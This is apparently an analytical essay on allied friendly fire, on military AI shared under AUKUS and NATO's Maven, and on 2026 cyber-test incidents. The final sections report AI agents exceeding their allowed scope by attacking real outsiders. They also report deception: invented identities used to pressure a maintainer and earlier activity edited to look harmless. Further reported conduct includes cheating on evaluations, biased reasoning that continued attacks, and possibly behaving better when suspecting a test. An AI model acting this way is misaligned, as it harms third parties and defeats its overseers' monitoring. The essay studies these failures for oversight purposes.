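At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, three US Air Force F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. It was the third day of an American and Israeli war against Iran, which had been firing missiles and drones at Kuwait and other Gulf states. According to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences shot the aircraft down by mistake during active combat. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

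Kuwait's defence ministry at first reported only that several American aircraft had crashed. Jennings (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026* that neither government had identified which unit had fired or where. "Air defences" could mean ground-based missiles or fighter aircraft.

Most of the other early details came from unnamed sources. Three told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Rogoway (2026) repeated this on the defence site TWZ but could not confirm it. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited sources who also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. CENTCOM declined to comment. The Journal and the magazine may have spoken to some of the same people,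 so the magazine's report is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The physical evidence supports the same conclusion. A video showed one F-15E spinning down on fire with both tail fins missing. Rogoway and a former Air Force pilot quoted by the magazine both thought the damage and the survival of all six crew suggested small missiles fired from behind. Heat-seeking missiles would also have given the crews little or no warning. However, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported on 5 March that most opinion blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot. It speculated about a link to AI but offered no evidence that an AI system was involved.

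Neither government appears to have published the results of an investigation since. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, wrote in late September that specialists who studied the images thought an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the aircraft, but that the reasons for the mistake were still not fully clear. The Pentagon's inspector general reported on the war that month, but its assessment of losses covered only April to June. In October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still attributed the losses only to friendly fire over Kuwait and cited CENTCOM's statement from March.

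A Kuwaiti F/A-18 seems the more likely explanation, which would make this a different kind of accident from the losses of 2003. A pilot who fired from behind in daylight may have been close enough to identify the target by eye, as the pilots were in 1994, and a failure of that sort would be little evidence about automation. If a Patriot was responsible, the lessons of 2003 had not reached a partner that bought the same weapon. The case is good evidence that allies still shoot down each other's aircraft, but it will remain poor evidence about the causes until the investigators publish their findings.

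The public record also doesn't show whether the F-15Es were answering IFF challenges, whether the Kuwaitis sent any, or whether anyone had told the Kuwaitis that the aircraft would be there. These facts would settle which assumption was wrong. The former pilot stressed that the lack of a reply alone would not have justified firing, because a pilot who gets no friendly reply should go and look, and an aircraft that is just flying along has shown no hostile intent.

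The ratio of friends to enemies in the air was probably much less lopsided than in 2003 because Iran was launching drones and missiles in large numbers. A hostile label over Kuwait was therefore more likely to be right. The defenders were also tense, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. If the reports about a single F/A-18 are correct, the three losses may have come from one mistake, since a pilot who has decided that one aircraft in a group is hostile has little reason to check the others.

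Crews in both wars were ready to fire so quickly because an enemy was attacking or might attack at any moment, although neither the British inquiry nor Hawley attributes the 2003 losses to enemy jamming or deception. Partners who have no enemy usually have time to telephone each other, so these cases are more relevant to allies whose AI targeting systems might warn them of an attack than to a company and an institute testing a model in peacetime.

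This sort of mistake also happens within a single country's forces. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two of the US Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one of them, according to Task & Purpose. The crew ejected safely. On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot also ejected safely. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted the F-16.

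## Military AI shared between allies

Allies now share software that finds and labels targets, as well as radar data and airspace. One country may train a model on a second country's data and a third may fly it on a drone, so each relies on work it did not do. The two best-documented examples are the AI trials of the AUKUS pact and NATO's Maven Smart System. Most of the public information about both comes from the governments, officers and companies involved, who have reasons to emphasize successes.

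### Models exchanged under AUKUS

AUKUS is a security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Its first pillar provides Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers other military technology, including AI.

The AUKUS partners held their first AI trial on 28 April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Drones and vehicles from the three countries worked together to find and track military targets. Engineers retrained the models while the drones were in the air, and the countries exchanged models, according to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*. A drone could therefore be running a model that another country had trained and engineers had retrained since take-off.

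Defense Advancement reports that the joint teams tested the models, quickly updated them to recognise new targets and shared the updates across the coalition. Most of the ground vehicles it lists were British, such as the Challenger 2 tank, and only one came from the former Eastern Bloc, so good results at Upavon would be limited evidence of how well the models recognise an enemy's vehicles elsewhere.

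The next year's trial was in the United States. According to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, a joint team again retrained models and loaded them onto several countries' drones, which a human operator could use to locate and destroy ground targets. The strikes were simulated. Kimberly Sablon, an American defence official, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data.

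The three AUKUS countries tested autonomous and crewed vessels off Southern California in October 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*). But *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian research institute ASPI, warned in December that successful experiments do not by themselves get equipment to military users. Any danger from exchanging these AI models is therefore still mostly in the future.

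The British government promises "context-appropriate meaningful human control" over the systems and says it will put them on national equipment once they are proven. The partners' announcements leave out how accurate a model has to be, whether a retrained model needs a new test before another country uses it, and who would answer for a mistake if one country supplied the model and another the drone. Classified agreements may cover all of this. A rule on retesting matters most, because a test result applies only to the version tested, and these models can change during a flight.

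### NATO's Maven Smart System

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, gathers data from many military systems and uses AI to help staff interpret intelligence, plan operations and choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse video from drones. On 25 March 2025 NATO bought a version for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase came only six months after the requirement was stated, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from NCIA, the NATO agency that bought it.

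NATO agreed to buy Palantir's Maven without holding a competition. Nine member countries were already using the system, a NATO representative told Rozouvan (2025) in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven that spring at an exercise that checks whether members' systems work together, but for technical reasons it did not plan to test the system officially there.

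Larger exercises followed. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) reports that Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of NATO's Maven team, described one in late 2025 as the command's first real test of the technology. In March 2026, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO headquarters about to receive Maven, was still cautious: "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, 2026).

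NATO's Maven Smart System met all of the command's requirements on 22 June and received full security accreditation, which lets NATO use it on its classified network for real missions as well as exercises (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026).

Security accreditation covers how well a system protects secrets, not how accurately it identifies targets. NATO says it tested Maven extensively, but when Major General Ruprecht von Butler described the tests in the spring 2026 exercise, the functions he named were writing exercise scripts and producing the opposing side's responses. NATO may have measured how accurately Maven identifies targets, but it has not announced any results. An ally that hears "fully accredited" could easily assume that somebody has checked Maven's accuracy, much as American lawyers in 1961 assumed that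 "custody" meant guards.

NATO has been more open about data and updates. In *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David told SIGNAL Media that NATO owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. Countries can also restrict how others use the data they supply. If a country tags an image "not for targeting", Maven can keep it out of the targeting process. This is better than relying on 10,000 users to remember the restriction, but it still depends on the supplier tagging the image.

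Military staff also build their own applications inside Maven. They had made roughly 50 by June 2026, and David expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). He did not explain who checks an application before another headquarters relies on it.

NATO has principles on responsibility for AI, but few details are public. A NATO officer's slides, Gustave's *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (2026), list accountability and traceability among the alliance's principles for AI and mention a review board for data and AI. Neither the slides nor the purchase notice explains who would be responsible if Maven's output led one ally to attack another.

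### Lin-Greenberg's obstacles, six years later

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI would make it harder for allies to operate together and to agree on what to do.

He expected some allies to have military AI and others to lack it, leaving a few countries to do most of the work. Something similar happened over Kosovo in 1999, when many NATO members had few precision weapons. NATO has partly avoided this by buying one system for its shared headquarters. The main division in 2026 was over dependence on an American supplier. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026). France was testing its own system, Arcadia. A German admiral ruled out Palantir for his forces' planned cloud and AI project because he considered it "unthinkable"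 to give company staff access to national data, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026).

Sharing data has gone better than Lin-Greenberg feared. Allies usually give each other finished intelligence reports, which hide the sources, but training a model can take large amounts of raw data, which may expose them. Countries also store the same kind of data in different formats. But the AUKUS partners have trained models together, and NATO connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year. Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent. Tagging an image "not for targeting" prevents honest mistakes inside Maven, but it doesn't stop a government from copying the image and using it elsewhere. Lin-Greenberg noted that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for fighting Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria.

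An enemy might also corrupt the training data, probably through the ally with the weakest computer security, and the damage would spread to everyone who used the shared model. Lin-Greenberg's evidence was an academic experiment in which researchers made software mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. He also worried about faked orders in a commander's voice, which soldiers unfamiliar with their allies' procedures might obey. Both predictions are hard to check from public information, because an army that had fallen for such a trick would have good reason to keep quiet.

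He was right about speed. AFCEA, an association for military communications, cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Those strikes are weaker evidence about alliances, because the United States did not need 32 governments to agree on each target. In the 1970s, NATO's estimate of how long the Soviet bloc needed to prepare an invasion fell from 30 days to 14, which cut the time allied leaders had to decide from a week to four days. AI could reduce that time to minutes. David has said his team is connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", which would pass targets from one country's sensors to another's weapons.

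Lin-Greenberg proposed that allies agree beforehand on what junior commanders may do without asking for approval. He admitted that these commanders might then use force in ways their governments did not want. The Patriot crews of 2003 had this kind of authority for self-defense, and one crew used it to shoot down the British Tornado.

Allies also differ in how far they trust AI. Lin-Greenberg cited a 2018 survey in which 25 percent of Americans but only 13 percent of Japanese said they trusted it, although the opinions of officers would have been more useful. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) reported that the United States and its allies still had no common standard for military AI, and that their views on targeting had moved further apart as the United States backed away from guidelines that 60 countries endorsed in 2024.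 It suggested starting with less disputed uses, such as logistics and cyber defence. This seems sensible, but it would leave the decisions most likely to cause friendly fire without a common standard.

Lin-Greenberg expected enemies to use fake videos to make allies doubt each other. In October 2026, such doubts arose without enemy involvement. Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite service, that stopped terminals from working on fast-moving platforms and made interceptor drones harder to use. Palantir then tried to reassure Europeans that NATO's Maven AI system had no "kill switch" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). A Palantir executive said that neither the company nor the American government could turn it off (Fox and Lion, 2026, *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink*).

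Even if NATO's Maven system has no kill switch, that doesn't mean NATO could manage for long without Palantir, which supplies it. NATO decides when to install updates, but it still needs someone to write them. A government might hear "no kill switch" and assume that the system would keep working after a serious quarrel with Washington. NATO could test this by using Maven in a long exercise without Palantir's help.

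### Passing a test for the wrong reason

A model can pass an honestly run test and still be unfit for use. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, explains how this happens when a system is misaligned, meaning that it has learned an objective other than the intended one.

In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a computer game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. In another experiment, people watching through a camera trained a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

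These examples come from laboratories, and CNAS infers the military danger from them. A targeting system that has learned to find the wrong things may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, because it will find more of them. Hidden faults are also more likely to appear in war, because conditions are unfamiliar and the enemy is trying to confuse the system.

Misalignment is a particular problem for allies because asking whether a model passed its tests doesn't reveal it. For example, one country might train a model to recognise tanks using pictures of tanks parked on airfields, and the model might learn to recognise the airfields instead. If an ally asked whether the model had passed its tests, the country could truthfully say yes. The ally could repeat the tests and get the same result, unless it used pictures taken somewhere else.

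CNAS argues that for high-stakes uses, officials need to know what happened during a model's training as well as how it performs. Allies sharing a model might therefore have to hand over some of the sensitive data that Lin-Greenberg expected them to withhold. Allies may also accept different levels of risk. In a strategy published in January 2026, the Pentagon judged that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, and an ally receiving an American model might disagree.

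### A worked illustration: a score of 0.8

Even a model that has learned the right objective can mislead an ally if the surroundings change. In a hypothetical example, a shared target-recognition model gives an object a score of 0.8. In testing, half of all objects were real targets, as were 80 percent of those that scored 0.8. The score therefore raised the odds that an object was a real target from even to 4 to 1.

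In the ally's terrain there are many more civilian trucks, and only about 23 percent of objects are real targets. The odds start at roughly 0.31 to 1. If the model is just as good at telling a target from a truck as before, a score of 0.8 still multiplies them by four:

$$0.306 \times 4 \approx 1.22, \qquad \frac{1.22}{1 + 1.22} \approx 55\%$$

Two allies each apply their own rules of engagement, the orders that define when a force may fire. Ally A's commanders may attack if they are at least 75 percent sure of a target. One of them sees a score of 0.8, takes it to mean 80 percent sure, and attacks.

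Ally B is stricter, requiring its commanders to be at least 90 percent sure and to have reports from two countries' systems. B's commander sees a score of 0.8 from A's drone and another 0.8 from B's own. Treating them as independent, the commander starts from even odds and multiplies by four twice, which gives 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But both drones run the same model on much the same input, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and the second report adds almost no information.

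| | Ally A | Ally B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty the rules require | 75% | 90% |
| Certainty the commander believes they have | 80% | 94% |
| Actual chance of a real target | 55% | about 55% |
| Mistakes expected in 100 attacks | 20 | 6 |
| Actual mistakes in 100 attacks | 45 | about 45 |

Both commanders follow their rules, but the stricter one's estimate is less accurate. Even two independent reports would have given B only about 83 percent confidence in this terrain, which is below B's limit.

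Either ally could discover the problem by checking some local objects in person. Based on the tests, they would expect about 32 of 40 objects that scored 0.8 to be real targets. They would find about 22, a gap too large to be explained by chance. They would need to repeat the check after each retraining, because a score of 0.8 from the new version may mean something different.

Real rules of engagement don't usually set percentages, and commanders normally have other evidence. But the same mistake could happen with a label such as "probable target" if one ally chose the label for its own conditions and another used it elsewhere.

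### One picture of the battlefield

Supporters of shared AI can reply that allies already kill each other by mistake because they know too little about each other, and that systems like Maven reduce this ignorance. In his interview with SIGNAL, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, head of AI on NATO's Maven team, compared such systems to the radios that let tanks and aircraft work together in the Second World War. He was talking about fighting more effectively, but the argument extends easily to preventing friendly fire.

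The earlier cases support it, because the fighter pilots of 1994 and the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado both lacked information that others on their own side had. NATO had a similar problem in Afghanistan, where more than three dozen countries arrived with separate computer networks and had no shared view of the battlefield for coordinating artillery. Lin-Greenberg describes how the alliance largely solved this by building a shared network. That network is a good precedent, although it did not depend on AI.

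A shared picture of the battlefield helps when one ally knows something the others need, but if the picture is wrong, every ally sees the same false label, including any that might otherwise have objected. In the friendly-fire cases of 1994 and 2003, missing information was the more common problem, so a shared picture would probably prevent more accidents than it caused. That benefit depends on allies keeping some way of identifying aircraft and vehicles that does not use the shared model, such as identification friend or foe (IFF) or a second look.

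Neither Lin-Greenberg's article nor the announcements from NATO and the AUKUS governments describe a case in which a shared AI system harmed an ally. *Off Target* describes the Patriot losses of 2003 as failures of conventional software, and New Lines Magazine had no evidence for its suggestion that AI was involved over Kuwait. The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because NATO's system has had full approval for less than six months and armed forces often keep the details of such accidents secret.

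### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Allies that share a model also depend on the company that made it, which may disagree with them about how to use it. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon said it did not intend to do either, but insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

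The two sides openly disagreed about whether a supplier or the government should decide how the military uses a model. Both had stated their positions publicly and understood what the other wanted, so no exchange of information would have settled the dispute. By the rough test used for the other cases, this was not a coordination failure.

The two sides also disagreed about facts. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and CNAS traces the confrontation partly to different views on how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models. Joint tests might have narrowed this disagreement, but they would not have ended the dispute, because the Pentagon objected to a company having a veto even over things the Pentagon did not plan to do.

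An ally that relied on the same models could have lost access because of a dispute it had no part in. NATO's Maven was less exposed to this risk. Gustave's slides list its language models as Mistral Small, from a French company, and Meta's Llama. Both companies publish the weights, so NATO can keep running its copies even if a supplier stops cooperating.

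## Safety tests that reached real computers, 2026

There is no public record of shared military AI harming an ally, but safety tests of AI models harmed outsiders in 2026. That summer, Anthropic and the British government each discovered that models being tested had attacked companies or people unconnected to the tests.

The tests were cybersecurity exercises called capture the flag. The tester builds an imitation network, known as a range, hides a piece of data (the flag) on one of its machines, and tells the model to break in and get it. Testers usually switch off the company's safeguards first, so that they measure how dangerous the model is rather than how well the safeguards work. With the safeguards off, something else has to keep the model inside the range.

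### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular is an outside firm that builds ranges for Anthropic and helps run tests on them. In every test that went wrong, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

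| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems during a test. Anthropic did not notice. |
| April | The earliest of three more incidents took place, again without anyone at Anthropic noticing. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. |
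| 23 July | Anthropic began to review its own tests. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs of internet access. |
| 24 July | Anthropic had identified three incidents. |
| 27 July | It notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations, reaching two. |
| 30 July | It published an account. |
| August | It found the January incident. |
| 9 September | It published the January incident and a longer analysis of the other three. |

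Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage that Anthropic found in July. The invented company it was meant to attack had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company and got into a database of live records. Each time, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into the public repository that programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real computers installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that computer to enter the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

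The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them. The first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six problematic runs. It relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a group of connected tests. Anthropic found these tests, including the January incident, in August while collecting transcripts for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

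Before July, Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. This is a poor way to find rare events. If a company checks a randomly chosen share *s* of its runs, and six of them are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad run is

$$1-(1-s)^6$$

A 1 percent sample of the company's runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including a bad run, and a 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, the company would have to check about 39 percent of its runs, and the checker would still have to recognise the bad run as bad.

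### What the companies misunderstood

Anthropic did not explain in July what each company had expected the other to do, and its two descriptions of what happened are hard to reconcile. It called the episode a misunderstanding, which suggests that the companies had different beliefs. Irregular might have thought, for example, that Anthropic wanted a connection. But Anthropic also called the connection a misconfiguration that neither company knew about, which would mean that both held the same mistaken belief.

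If the two companies had different beliefs about whether the range was sealed, comparing their specifications would have exposed the problem. If both believed it was sealed, someone had to test the connection. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Either company could presumably have done this, but each had some reason to think it had already been taken care of, which resembles the volunteer's dilemma.

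Anthropic's instructions made the mistake worse. They falsely told the model that it had no internet connection, which gave it a reason to treat real computers as part of the test. They also set no limits on where it could look for the flag. An order to stay off the internet would still have applied when the connection turned out to be open.

Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This policy is sensible even if Irregular duplicates some of the work, because Anthropic does not have to wait for anyone else.

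### AISI's deliberate choice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, deliberately connected its range to the internet because the models needed to download tools and it wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the exercise compared a new range with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, AI agents (models working through many steps on their own) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

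Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that all 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages for agents in other runs, and some of those agents later used accounts it had left behind, so the 10 runs are not independent.

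On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it only in an isolated environment. The agents did not try to break into AISI's own systems. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

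AISI attributed the misbehavior partly to the agents' persistence. When the intended route to the flag failed, they kept looking for others. The task was hard, and in some runs the prompt mistakenly implied that no permitted solution existed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Two of AISI's own judgements also mattered. It had decided with earlier models that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It also had not forbidden the agents to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people. AISI said it had not previously been clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

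The risk judgement became outdated because AISI's staff kept to a standard procedure while the models changed. This is almost the reverse of the practical drift that Snook described in northern Iraq.

UK AISI had evidence that should have prompted a review. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but the finding was a good reason to doubt that training alone would keep a model within the intended task.

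### Who relied on what

Five things could have kept the models away from outsiders.

| Protection | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Anthropic relied on Irregular's range being sealed, but it was open. | AISI opened it deliberately and isolated only its own systems. |
| Company safeguards | Off, to measure the model's full ability | Off, for the same reason |
| Instructions | They stated that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to search. | They did not forbid using the internet against outsiders. |
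| Monitoring | Mostly checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards | General security monitoring, which raised the alarm on the fourth day |
| The model's own conduct | The last protection left once the network was open | AISI had thought training might make explicit limits unnecessary. |

In the case in the last row, AISI ran the test but left part of the containment to the model's training, which the companies had done. Anthropic wrote in July that running a model without safeguards is safe only if the test setup keeps it contained. If Anthropic already held this view when AISI began its runs, each organisation was relying on the other to contain the model. That is uncertain, because Anthropic published its view only after finding its own incidents. AISI said open access and disabled safeguards had been common practice, so Anthropic may well have known how AISI tested.

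The two failures also overlapped in time. By Friday 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5, tested without safeguards, had attacked real systems. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests began the next day; two involved OpenAI's model and the rest involved Mythos 5. Neither Anthropic's July announcement nor AISI's incident report mentions a warning from Anthropic to AISI during those days. A warning about Irregular's faulty network might have seemed irrelevant to AISI, which had opened its own network on purpose, but AISI needed to know how the model had behaved.

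Anthropic found the incidents only that Friday and did not notify even Irregular until the Monday, so it would be harsh to blame it for a weekend's delay. But an agreed rule requiring companies to tell everyone testing a model as soon as it attacks somebody might have stopped AISI's runs before the worst of them.

AISI seems to have shared its own discovery quickly. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), it promptly brought in organisations including the companies, GitHub (which hosted the open-source project), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CAISI, the US government centre that tests frontier models. AISI then searched its older tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers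 in UK cyber test*.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It had told the models they were offline, so it thought they were arguably reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Its evidence was mostly their chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem.

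By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was describing two alignment problems as well as a failure of operational security. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of the original explanation. The models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. They had also been reckless, continuing with the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

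The first explanation had suited Anthropic, because a network configuration is easier to fix than a model's behavior and the error reflects less badly on the product. But Anthropic looked for evidence against that explanation and published what it found within six weeks.

Most of that evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of computer output from the incident, without anything that had come before it, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said that 79 percent of the pieces probably did. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies were answering a direct question and the original was not. But the researchers also paused the original run at many points and asked the model a question. Soon after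 the model committed itself to publishing the package, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but almost none did at the point when it published.

The researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 decided to publish and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without the new signs. Telling the model outright that the computer was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing by that route, though in 22 percent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

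Telling the model to stay within the task worked for a short time. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90 percent of replays. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40 percent. The real runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so a limit stated once at the beginning might have little effect by the end. Anthropic's experiment did not test delays of that length.

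The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it was permitted, and in replays it attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better instructions might therefore have been enough to stop it. The research model had seemed the most encouraging in July because it stopped by itself, but in most replays it carried on, so Anthropic concluded that it may have stopped by luck.

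Anthropic also tested monitors it had built since the incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after the fact would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's false claim that nothing real was at risk. Testers would be wrong to count the model's judgement and such a monitor as separate protections, since the same false claim defeated both. Allies make a similar mistake when they treat reports from two drones running the same model as independent evidence. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

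Anthropic could not find a single cause. It suspected that training tasks that reward cheating had contributed, so it trained a model on 80 such tasks to test this. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems more than Anthropic's public models did. But if ordinary training tasks were directly encouraging biased reasoning, it should have become more common during normal training, and it had not.

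### AISI replays the attack

On 23 October, AISI published its own study of the models' behaviour, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It examined the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

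After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. It attacked anyway in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked the models only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

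Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 gave more plainly invalid reasons than the other models. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have had the same file.

The fighter pilots of 1994 lacked the information that would have stopped them, but Mythos 5 often continued after receiving the equivalent information. Sharing information prevents harm only if the recipient acts on it, and the earlier cases mostly gave no reason to doubt that recipients would.

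Anthropic published its own assessment of the AISI incident on the same day as AISI's study. The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested but disagreed about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In September, Anthropic had tentatively attributed the decline in biased reasoning to changes in training. AISI's researchers thought that one newer model, Opus 5.5, might have done well partly because it was more aware that its alignment might be under test.

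This disagreement matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass the test and still be dangerous in use. The evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. In Anthropic's own replication of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

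OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two of the company's earlier models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other AI models simulated everything in the test, so nobody was at risk. Fully simulated tests are safer, but they may be less informative about what a model would do outside a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

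METR could provide a more independent view. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI was sharing its transcripts with METR in October. METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents by early December.

### What coordination could have fixed

The Irregular incidents pass the rough test for a coordination failure. If Anthropic and Irregular had each known that the other had not checked the connection, one of them would very probably have checked it, and Anthropic believes that a properly isolated range would have prevented the incidents. The AISI case passes less clearly. AISI knew that the network was open and the safeguards were off, but it lacked a current estimate of what the models would do in those conditions. Anthropic had learned part of this only a day before the trouble started.

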